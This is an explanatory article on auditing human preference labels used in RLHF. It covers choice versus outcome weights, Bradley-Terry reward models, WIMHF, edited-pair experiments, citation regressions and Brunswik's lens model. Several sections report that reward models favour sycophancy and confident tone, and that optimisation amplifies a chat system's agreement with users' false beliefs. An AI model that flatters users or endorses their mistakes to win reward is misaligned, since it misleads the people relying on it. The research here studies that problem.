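# Auditing human preference labels for features that raters overweight relative to outcomes

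## What does it mean for a rater to overweight a feature?

Companies train AI chat systems partly on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same request a person judged better. That person, the rater, may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user who was shown two answers side by side. Raters respond to features, which are measurable properties of an answer such as its length, its confidence or the number of its citations. An auditor of preference labels tries to learn which features sway raters, and whether those features help the people who later use the answers as much as they sway raters. Raters overweight a feature when it influences their choices more, relative to other features, than its link with outcomes warrants. This definition is easy to misapply because several different faults, and some things that are not faults, leave similar patterns in the labels.

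### From one label to a trained system

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Vanuatu. One answer reads "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville", and the other reads "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila". The second answer is correct. Both sentences come from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an experiment on how people react when a language model sounds certain or doubtful. Different groups saw each sentence, but together they make a pair that is hard to rate. A rater who knows the capital will pick the hedged answer, while one who doesn't know it and has no time to look it up has little to go on except the tone.

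Say the rater picks Luganville. The dataset now holds the question, the two answers and a mark showing which one the rater chose. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as a preference on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a binary signal before training, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that the labels indicate which response won "but not why". The label also doesn't establish that the winner is correct. It records that one person judged it better than the one alternative on the screen, and as Lambert notes, both may have been wrong.

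The developer then uses the labels to train a reward model, which learns to score answers. Lambert sets out the usual method step by step in *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course. It starts from a language model and adds a layer that outputs a single number for each answer. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. Our label therefore raises the score of the Luganville answer. It also slightly raises the score of whatever that answer has in common with other winners, which may be the words "I'm sure" or merely the absence of "maybe".

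In the last step, the chat system writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the system's starting behaviour. Raters don't need to see these answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use AI-generated labels, and Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

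### Scores, weights and outcomes

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score s and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(rater picks A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A leads by 1, it wins 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, 88%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes.

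Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number per answer determines them, that only the difference between the numbers matters, and that it makes no difference who the annotator is. Real labels often violate these assumptions, and the last one causes a problem discussed below.

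A single number per answer does not yet explain anything. To learn what lies behind the choices, an auditor writes the score as a weighted sum of features:

s(A) = w₁f₁(A) + w₂f₂(A) + … + wₙfₙ(A)

Here f₁ might be confidence and f₂ length. Substituting this sum into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a choice model, which predicts which answer raters choose from the differences in features. Each coefficient w is a choice weight. The sum is a simplification because a neural reward model contains no such list of weights, but some people deliberately build reward models this way. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* does so for teaching, and *From Constitutions to Control* does so for inspection, with one coefficient for each criterion in a written rubric. Its model, when fitted to the choices of Gemma, an AI model given a written set of principles, had a positive coefficient for sycophancy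 (agreeing with or flattering the user), although the principles discourage it. This pattern would be easy to miss when reading the labels one at a time.

The other half of the comparison needs an outcome, which is what happens after an answer is used, such as a task being solved, a lesson being remembered, or a parcel reaching the right island. Often nobody can observe the outcome of interest, so the auditor uses an outcome proxy, a measurable substitute. For example, the auditor might record whether a user returns instead of whether the user benefited. An outcome model uses the same features to predict which answer leads to the better outcome, and its coefficients are the outcome weights.

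Some invented numbers show how the two sets of weights work together. Let confidence and correctness each be 1 or 0. Suppose raters give confidence a choice weight of 1.5 and correctness a choice weight of 1, while the outcome weights are 0.5 and 3. The Luganville answer is ahead by one on confidence and behind by one on correctness, so its score leads by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and raters choose it 62% of the time. In the outcome model it trails by 2.5, and it leads to the better outcome only 8% of the time. Relative to correctness, confidence has nine times the influence on the choice that it has on the outcome. In general, raters overweight feature j relative to feature k when

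(choice weight of j) / (choice weight of k) > (outcome weight of j) / (outcome weight of k)

provided that k has a positive weight in both models.

Why ratios? Because the overall size of the weights reflects how consistent the choices are as well as what the raters care about. Take a tired rater whose choice weights are 0.25 for confidence and 1.5 for correctness, exactly half the outcome weights. This rater picks Port Vila 78% of the time, where the outcome favours it 92% of the time, and so makes plenty of mistakes. But the balance between the two features is right, and the rater overweights neither. (How to estimate and compare such weights on real labels is a matter for later.)

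A feature can therefore predict choices very well without being overweighted. Length is the standard example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that preferring the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare AI answers. That figure alone is not evidence that voters overweight length. A longer answer may be longer because it covers an exception that the shorter one left out, and the paper acknowledges that features of this kind each carry some signal about quality. If length helps users as much as it sways voters, the voters are not overweighting it.

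The same is true of confidence, as the experiment with the Vanuatu answers shows. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities with answers from an imaginary agent called Marvin, and chose each time whether to rely on his answer or look it up. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. In one group, Marvin sounded sure only when he was right. Those participants based their choices almost entirely on his tone and averaged 97% accuracy on questions that few of them could have answered alone. In another group, Marvin sometimes sounded sure when he was wrong. During the first twenty rounds, only 66% of his confident answers were correct, and participants relied on the wrong ones 73% of the time.

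*Relying on the Unreliable* describes this as overreliance, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) has since taken up the question in several languages. The harm is real enough. Yet if 66% of confident answers are right, someone who relies on all of them gains about 0.32 points a round on average, against nothing for looking them up. For a participant with no other clue, trusting the confident answers was the better bet. So the 73% measures what overconfident answers cost people, which is worth knowing, but it does not establish that they gave confidence too much weight. (They were also deciding whether to rely on one answer, which is a different task from choosing between two.)

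### Error, taste and exaggeration

A rater makes an error when the choice fails by the rater's own standard, as when the rater wanted the true answer but picked the false one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people are more likely to believe a statement when it is asserted confidently, and that complex language may make its source seem knowledgeable. Errors of this kind push choices in a consistent direction, unlike random slips such as misclicks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) emphasizes this distinction because random slips tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, while consistent errors do not. Random slips shrink all the feature weights together, as with the tired rater above, and only a consistent bias raises one weight relative to the rest.

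Differences in taste are distinct from overweighting. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different AI systems, and asks which is better. No fact settles the question, so two raters who disagree may both be choosing as they intend. Lambert leaves open whether such disagreement is noise or signal. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent it because the model assumes that the rater's identity makes no difference. If half the raters give rhyme a weight of +1 and the other half give it −1, the pooled choice weight is zero, which describes none of them. Taste can also look like overweighting. A rater who likes short answers because she reads them on a phone will seem to give brevity too much weight if the chosen outcome doesn't measure her convenience.

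The labels may contain only a weak pattern, which the reward model then exaggerates during training. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined four datasets used to train an open-source reward model. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and in direct comparisons raters picked hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones. "I'm sure" was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the labels show a mild dislike of doubt rather than a preference for stated certainty. The reward model, however, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 means the plain statement should win more than 99 times in 100. The comparison with the labels is rough because the scores come from fragments of answers about capital cities, which are unlike most of the training texts, but the difference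 is very large.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a more controlled comparison. It used a language model to rewrite answers to amplify length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, one at a time, then compared human judgments on the pairs with reward models' choices. On average, the amplified feature had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with the reward-model choices. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but this is true only of the sizes of the correlations. Because the signs are opposite, the reward models favoured features that people, on the whole, mildly disliked.

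In the training labels, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, slightly above chance. Yet on the rewritten jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Some of the gap may come from the test itself, since Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that readers notice a feature more when nothing else differs. Still, an auditor who infers how raters weigh features from a reward model risks blaming them for overweighting that arose in training, so a claim that raters overweight a feature has to rest on the labels they gave.

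### Why small errors grow

A bias of a few percentage points might be harmless if people only used the labels to compile statistics, but it also affects systems trained on them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who ask whether distressing working conditions could shift raters' judgments, work through an example. Raters normally choose two answers equally often, but a fifth of the labels come from raters whose chance of picking the first answer is 15 percentage points higher than normal. This moves the overall rate from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the new rate exactly scores the first answer higher than the second by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same workforce would estimate the 0.53 more precisely but wouldn't change it.

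The chat system is trained next. In the idealised case, a shift in the score gap between two answers multiplies the odds of producing the first rather than the second by exp(shift / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting system. A shift of 0.12 raises the odds by 13% when λ is 1, more than triples them when λ is 0.1, and multiplies them by eleven when λ is 0.05. The size of the lean here is illustrative, and the paper does not measure the effect in real systems, but the same formula would apply to a lean from any source, such as a taste for confident phrasing.

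Whether a lean grows under optimisation depends on the answers the system already produces. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates with higher reward among the starting system's own answers. Reward is measured on an exponential scale here, so a few very high scores can determine the result. They tested this on questions in which the user suggests a false belief or disputes the system's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

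They then drew several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, which is a simple form of optimisation. As the number of draws increased, the system agreed with the false belief more often on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. The theory also implies that the damage is limited when a system almost never endorses the false belief to begin with, because optimisation then has very little to amplify.

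## Which features move raters' choices, and how are they found?

To catch a bias before training amplifies it, an auditor has to find the features behind it. Asking raters for their reasons is of limited help. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that raters' written explanations are often brief or noisy, and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately. Researchers therefore infer the features from raters' choices, or alter the answers and see whether the choices change.

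All of these methods yield choice weights or something close to them, but none of them alone shows that raters overweight a feature. Showing that also requires an outcome weight, and none of these studies recorded what happened after a person used an answer.

### Regression on features chosen in advance

The most direct method is to choose a few features, measure them in both answers and fit a model of raters' choices. Movva and colleagues list earlier analyses of length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the last by Sharma and colleagues in 2023. Each analysis started from a feature that the researchers already suspected of influencing raters.

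Raters may overweight citations, because references make an answer look reliable whether or not anyone opens them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers vote between two AI answers to a scientific question. Both AI systems in a pair worked from the same retrieved documents. The analysis excludes ties and pairs in which either answer had no citations.

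Hou and colleagues' regression includes the number of citations in an answer and their diversity as separate variables. Diversity is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper eight times scores 0. Eight citations split evenly between two papers score 1, and four citations to four different papers score 2, so an answer can have fewer but more diverse citations than its rival. The regression also includes the average age of the cited papers, the length of the answer, and the share of its content that the other answer doesn't cover.

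A plain regression would run into trouble here because 23 AI models wrote the answers. Suppose one of them writes excellent answers and also happens to cite sparingly. The regression would then credit sparse citation with votes that the model earned in other ways. Hou and colleagues instead use a mixed-effects logistic model, which in simplified form is

log-odds(rater picks A) = β₁·Δdiversity + β₂·Δcount + … + u(model A) + v(model B) + …

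Each Δ is the difference between the two answers, measured in standard deviations, and the β's are choice weights shared by all comparisons. The terms u and v account for how well each AI model's answers do in general. Other terms let a choice weight vary between subjects, types of question or pairs of models. A ranking of the AI models by u and v agrees closely with SciArena's own leaderboard (rank correlation 0.92), so u and v seem to capture which models the voters like.

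The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning with human raters changes, in percentage points, when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals. The right-hand column gives results from the same analysis on ResearchQA, a much smaller set of comparisons by annotators with doctoral-level expertise.

| Feature | SciArena (12,249 pairs) | ResearchQA (169 pairs) |
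|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Citation count | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Age of cited papers | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | no dates available |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not applicable | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

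In both datasets, raters preferred responses with more diverse citations and with fewer citations. The effects on SciArena are small. A response whose citations are one standard deviation more diverse than its competitor's wins about 52% of otherwise even comparisons, and the interval for this effect almost reaches zero.

Length had no reliable effect on raters' choices in SciArena but was the strongest influence in ResearchQA, although experts judged answers to scientific questions in both. Hou and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the annotators, procedure and pairs did. Another possible reason is that all the ResearchQA pairs compare the same two AI models, so the regression has no terms for the quality of each model. If one model tends to write answers that are both longer and better, the estimated effect of length will partly reflect the difference in quality.

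The estimates also depend on which features are in the regression. If an auditor drops diversity, the weight on citation count changes by roughly the weight on diversity times the correlation between the two. For ResearchQA, the new weight would be about −6.5 + 11.7r, where r is that correlation. The paper's checks on overlap between features would permit an r above about 0.55, and in that case a regression on count alone would suggest, from the same votes, that raters prefer more citations.

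A regression can only weigh features that someone has measured, and the one by Hou and colleagues has no measure of whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, although the raters could open the sources and check. If answers with many citations tend to include irrelevant ones, raters may have good reason to dislike those answers. Hou and colleagues present their results as correlations and do not claim that the features cause the raters' choices.

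### Letting the data suggest the features

Movva and colleagues' method doesn't require guessing which features influence raters' choices. The method, called WIMHF after the initials of the paper's title, starts from the answers and uses the labels only at the end.

WIMHF uses an embedding model to turn each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One answer is a plain yes, and the other is that it depends on what you believe, with emojis. The resulting list preserves much of the difference between the answers, but people can't interpret the numbers.

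A sparse autoencoder makes the list of differences between two answers readable. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a limited set of features, using only a few at a time. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to represent a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as emojis in one answer and none in the other. Movva and colleagues train one autoencoder for each dataset, with 32 features, of which about four are active in an average pair. Larger sets gave more redundant features and predicted the labels hardly any better.

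To name each feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and ask what most clearly distinguishes the two answers. Another language model then marks which answer better fits the resulting description in each of 300 pairs not used for naming. If these marks don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

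P(rater picks A) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γ·Δlength)

Here zⱼ is the value of feature j for the pair, and Δlength is the difference in word count. Each regression includes one feature plus length. This is enough to find features that go with winning, but the weights can't yet be used in the comparison of ratios that defines overweighting. Headings and bullet points tend to appear together with other things raters like, so βⱼ will include some of the influence of those other things. An auditor who wants comparable weights has to put the features into one regression.

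Leaving the labels until last also lets a developer see which preferences the dataset can measure. Movva and colleagues call the features from the first two steps the dataset's measurable preferences, since raters can only express a preference about something that differs between the two answers. The features that also predict the labels are its expressed preferences. If both answers in every pair sound certain, the labels contain no information about what raters think of doubt, however many the developer collects.

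Contributors to the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the answers in the two datasets vary in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 AI models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic at all. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to express diverse values and produced four answers to each request. Those answers differ in substance, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal about refusals from PRISM labels, but less about competing values.

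Across the datasets, raters preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. On Community Alignment, directness raises the win rate by 36 percentage points, and writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers it by 48 points. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a set of labels collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Chatbot Arena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, whereas PRISM raters dislike it, and that dislike is the strongest of the compared effects in PRISM. This difference needn't reflect poor judgement by either group, since PRISM contributors were discussing subjects such as abortion and religion.

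The effect of confidence also varies by dataset. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raises the win rate by 8 points. In PRISM, asserting definitive opinions instead of staying neutral lowers it by 8 points, but declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic lowers it by 14. In Community Alignment, whether an answer depends on the user's circumstances makes almost no difference. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowers the win rate by 14 points. An auditor would want to split that last feature in two, since an honest "I don't know" and an evasive reply deserve different treatment. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether.

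A feature's name can also be misleading. On Community Alignment, answers that mention sustainability do 34 points worse. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the raters apparently disliked the irrelevance. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as being in the political centre or on the left.

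The strongest feature on Chatbot Arena is refusal, which lowers the win rate by 31 points. In the comparisons where it is most active, one answer correctly declines a toxic request and the other often complies. Movva and colleagues treat these labels as unsafe and test the effect of flipping them, but they are applying their own standard of safety. Voters who wanted the toxic text and chose the answer containing it made no mistake by their own standard, so whether they overweight compliance depends on whose outcomes the audit measures.

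Individual raters differ too. For Community Alignment, which identifies its annotators, Movva and colleagues let the choice weights vary by annotator. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied far more than any other, and they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

There is some independent evidence that WIMHF finds real reasons. In 5,000 comparisons for which annotators had written explanations, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, against 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. WIMHF did not use the explanations. Its weights are still correlations, however, and the analysis excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, which is a serious limitation for an audit. Movva and colleagues removed these questions, which would include the one about the capital of Vanuatu, because correctness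 may dominate the choices there and the embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

### Editing one feature at a time

Regression and WIMHF both analyze unedited answers, in which features tend to occur together. Bharadwaj and colleagues separate the features by editing answers. For each pair, they rewrote an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it, and raters compared the two rewrites. They added the second rewrite because rewriting changes more than the instruction asks for, so comparing the first rewrite with the original would mix the effect of jargon with the effects of those other changes.

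For each of five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority view. Raters chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. Raters chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, and the reward models 47.5%. These gaps are in line with the opposite correlations in the previous section.

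Human raters share the reward models' preference for lists. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and raters did so about as often. The preference also appears in the labels used to train the reward models, where a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the lists helped anyone understand or remember the answer.

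Raters and reward models chose the more agreeable version about equally often, roughly half the time, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of the individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would conclude that the models had learned which flattering answers people like, when they had learned rather little about this. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges were more clearly biased, choosing the agreeable version around 75 to 85% of the time.

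Edited pairs can give the opposite result from ordinary answers. Jargon had a slight edge in the training labels but lost about four times out of five in the edited pairs. An isolated feature is more visible, but it may also matter that people who use technical terms usually have technical knowledge to offer. Ordinary answers with jargon tend to contain that knowledge, whereas the edits add only the terms. The two results also come from different people and different questions, which may explain part of the gap. The ordinary answers are better evidence of what a reward model will learn, because it trains on them, while the edited pairs are better evidence of what raters think of jargon itself.

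This assumes that each edit changes only one feature, which is not quite true. In the paper's example for length, the short version lists three benefits of exercise. The long one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, mentions cortisol, and refers to "cardiovascular system functionality". A rater who rejects the long version may be objecting to the jargon rather than the length. The samples are also small. With around 90 usable pairs, the 33.7% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the paper's agreement scores imply that all three raters agreed on only about one in six length pairs. The vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the researchers did the rating themselves, and they almost certainly knew what the study was testing.

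AI judges don't always favour long answers more than people do. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena pairs to four AI judges, and three favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation, while the human raters had no reliable preference. That agrees with the editing results. In ResearchQA, though, the human preference for length was about twice as strong as that of any AI judge.

Hou and colleagues also showed the AI judges answers with edited reference lists but otherwise unchanged text. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones, or scrambling the words in the titles, reduced the judges' preference for the altered answer by 6 to 20 points. Random past years lowered it more than future years did, which is odd because only the future years are obviously impossible. The judges clearly react to how references look, but it is unclear how much they assess whether the references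 are valid. The same test on human raters would be cheap to run and would help settle whether people who reward citations read them.

### Changing the tone and counting the errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compared the errors that raters noticed with the errors that more careful readers found. This comes closer to showing whether raters were mistaken about a confident answer than measuring how much confidence affects their choices, even with an edit that changes only confidence. The study is early and its AI systems are long out of date, but few later designs address the question as directly.

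The researchers asked five AI models to summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. They added hidden instructions to vary the tone or the complexity of the language. In some cases they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well, and in others to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked whether each answer contained various types of error, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true rate of each type of error.

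Raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. The effect of tone was clearest in the cautious answers. By the researchers' own check, these contained fewer factual errors than answers written under no special instruction, yet raters marked more. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, but raters apparently took their hesitant tone as a sign of inaccuracy.

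The researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers, but the raters counted about as many in those as in the simpler ones. When looking for errors, the raters seem to have ignored complexity, even though it was a useful clue. An audit for overweighted features alone would miss this.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but this doesn't show that raters rewarded assertiveness itself. As the paper acknowledges, assertive answers may be better, or good answers may strike people as assertive. The instructions also changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and although the main comparison excluded refusals, the remaining cautious answers still differed from the assertive ones in length and content.

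In a companion experiment, the researchers estimated how much different errors lower an answer's overall score, using a regression that shrinks weak weights to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it far less. This difference could reflect noisy measurement rather than raters underweighting accuracy. Different raters agreed closely on what counted as a refusal but less well on what counted as a factual error, and regressions tend to underestimate the weight of features that are measured noisily. Raters could care deeply about accuracy and still produce a small coefficient because they often fail to detect inaccuracy.

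The error marks also vary with raters' general impressions of an answer. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer to a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the request. A bad impression seems to lead raters to report more errors of every kind, and a hesitant tone may have the same effect.

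These results show that a confident tone distorts people's beliefs about accuracy, which is an error by the raters' own standard. They don't show that raters overweight tone, because they don't establish how much the distortion affects a choice between two answers or how tone's influence compares with the consequences for someone who acts on the answer.

### What named features leave out

All of these methods describe choices in terms of features that somebody can name, but some of what moves raters may be hard to name. One way to estimate how much is to compare how well the named features predict choices with how well a model that reads the full text does. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, where 0.5 is guessing. In the WIMHF study, the features reach 0.672 on average and a reward model reaches 0.766. Movva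 and colleagues report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The embeddings used to build the features already lose about a fifth of that improvement, so naming explains only part of the shortfall.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison on a much larger scale, with 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. It uses real-world judgements, such as accepting a research paper, awarding a prize or upvoting a joke. None of the data comes from raters comparing AI answers, so the numbers don't transfer directly to preference labels.

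For each task they build a model on measurements that a program can make and on written criteria that a language model applies to the text, for instance whether a story has "no stumbles read aloud". They train another model on the full text together with all those scores. The share of the preference that the criteria capture is then

(AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full text − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories written in response to prompts on Reddit, the criteria reach 0.665 and the full-text model reaches 0.792, which gives a share of 57%. The criteria typically capture 85% or more in code, maths, journalism and law, and they capture between 61 and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They did better on humour than Spangher and colleagues had expected. They capture about 85% for upvotes on jokes, which suggests that most of what makes a joke popular can be put into words.

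Spangher and colleagues tested whether better criteria would close the gap, with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. The fewer new criteria each round of searching turns up, the closer the list is to complete. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.668. Better wording of the criteria and stronger judges helped a little but did not close the gap. A full-text model can also pick up signals unrelated to quality, such as traces of the time of day when someone posted. Removing such signals lowers its score on the stories from 0.79 towards 0.73, so they account for part of the apparent gap but not all of it.

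The gap tends to be wider when more people judge. Editors' best-of lists of stories show no gap, while crowd votes show a gap of 57%. If the pattern carries over to AI answers, the votes of thousands of anonymous users will be harder to explain with named features than the labels of a few trained annotators. This is a guess, since nobody in the study rated AI answers. The gap consists of whatever a text model can learn from examples but a language model can't detect from a written description, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim that this is unspoken knowledge.

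Two annotators read texts that had scored highly with the full-text model but not on the criteria. They noticed clear writing that stated its point up front, twists near the end, and novelty. These features can be named, but they are hard to describe precisely enough for a language model to recognise reliably, so the regression omits them even though readers respond to them.

If the auditor doesn't measure a feature that influences raters, the regression's choice weights for measured features that tend to accompany it will include some of its influence. For example, writers who put the main point first often sound sure of it. If the auditor measures confidence but not clarity, some of the raters' preference for clear writing will appear in the results as a preference for confidence.

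## How have doctors and judges been tested for overweighting?

An auditor needs records of both choices and outcomes to show that raters overweight a feature. Hospitals and courts keep these records, including whether a scan found a blood clot and whether a released defendant appeared in court. Psychologists, and later economists, have used them to compare the features that sway experts with the features that predict outcomes. Their methods are the best available template for auditing preference labels, and their mistakes and disputes are just as useful.

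### The lens model

The comparison goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception in the first half of the twentieth century. Brunswik observed that people usually can't see the thing they want to know about. A doctor can't see a clot in a patient's lung, but she can see that the patient is short of breath and ask about recent surgery. Brunswik called these features cues. In his lens model, the cues stand between the person judging and the outcome, as a lens stands between an eye and an object. Each cue has some real link with the outcome and some influence on the person's judgement. These are the outcome weights and choice weights defined earlier, and people judge well when the two match.

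In 1964 another psychologist, Ledyard Tucker, expressed this in an equation. Suppose a doctor estimates the risk of a clot for several hundred patients, and we later learn which of them had one. We fit two linear regressions on the same features, one to predict the doctor's estimates and the other to predict the outcomes. Then

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

where

- rₐ, called achievement, is the correlation between the doctor's estimates and the outcomes;
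- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the outcome model's predictions, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from these features;
- Rₛ is the correlation between the doctor's estimates and the predictions of the model of the doctor, so it measures how consistently she uses the features;
- G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two models' predictions;
- C is the correlation between the two models' errors.

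The equation follows from using least-squares regression to split each estimate and each outcome into a part that the features predict and an error. The errors don't correlate with the features, so the predicted part of one can't correlate with the error of the other. Agreement between doctor and outcome can therefore come only from the predicted parts, which give the first term, and the errors, which give the second.

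A low G means that the person combines the features in the wrong proportions. The invented rater gave confidence a weight of 1.5 and correctness a weight of 1, while the outcome weights were 0.5 and 3. If the two features vary equally and independently, this rater's G is 0.68. The tired rater, whose weights were exactly half the outcome weights, has a G of 1 and a low Rₛ. The equation, like the comparison of ratios, therefore separates wrong proportions from inconsistency.

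An auditor who relied on G alone could miss problems, because G is a summary that doesn't identify the overweighted feature. It can also be high when the weights are badly wrong, if the features are correlated. If confidence and correctness had a correlation of 0.8, the first rater's G would rise to 0.96 with no change in the weights, because trusting confidence would then usually lead to the correct answer. The wrong weights could still cause errors later if the correlation weakened, for instance in answers from a system trained to sound confident.

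Tucker's equation also implies that a model of the doctor can outperform the doctor. The model applies her own weights with perfect consistency, so its achievement is G·Rₑ. If G is 0.68, Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.7 and C is zero, the doctor achieves 0.38 and the model achieves about 0.54. She can beat the model only if C is large enough, which requires her to notice something useful that the features leave out, or to combine the features in a useful way that a weighted sum can't represent.

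All this assumes that we know the outcome of every case, but in practice the expert's decision often determines whether anyone finds out. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that the classic psychological comparisons of experts with statistical rules largely ignored this problem and gave too little attention to whether the experts had other aims. The newer economic studies devote much of their effort to these two problems.

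### Which patients get a lung scan?

*Negative Tests and the Efficiency of Medical Care* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2014) studied whether emergency doctors in the United States send the right patients for CT scans to find pulmonary embolisms. A pulmonary embolism is a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually a blood clot. It can kill within hours, but its symptoms are shortness of breath, chest pain or a bloody cough, and many harmless conditions cause the first two. The study used 1.9 million emergency visits from 2000 to 2009 by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

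The scan suits the purpose because a positive result almost always leads to immediate treatment, which appears in the insurance records. Doctors learn little from a negative result about what else might be wrong, so Abaluck and colleagues can treat a negative scan as having no value. Emergency doctors are also not paid for ordering the scan, which removes an obvious motive for ordering too many.

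In simplified form, their model supposes that doctor d orders a scan when

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u > t_d

The x's are features in the records, such as age, race, earlier illnesses and recent surgery, and the b's are the doctors' weights on them. The term u is whatever the doctor noticed that the records omit, and t_d is that doctor's threshold. Abaluck and colleagues compare how the features predict scanning with how they predict a positive result among scanned patients.

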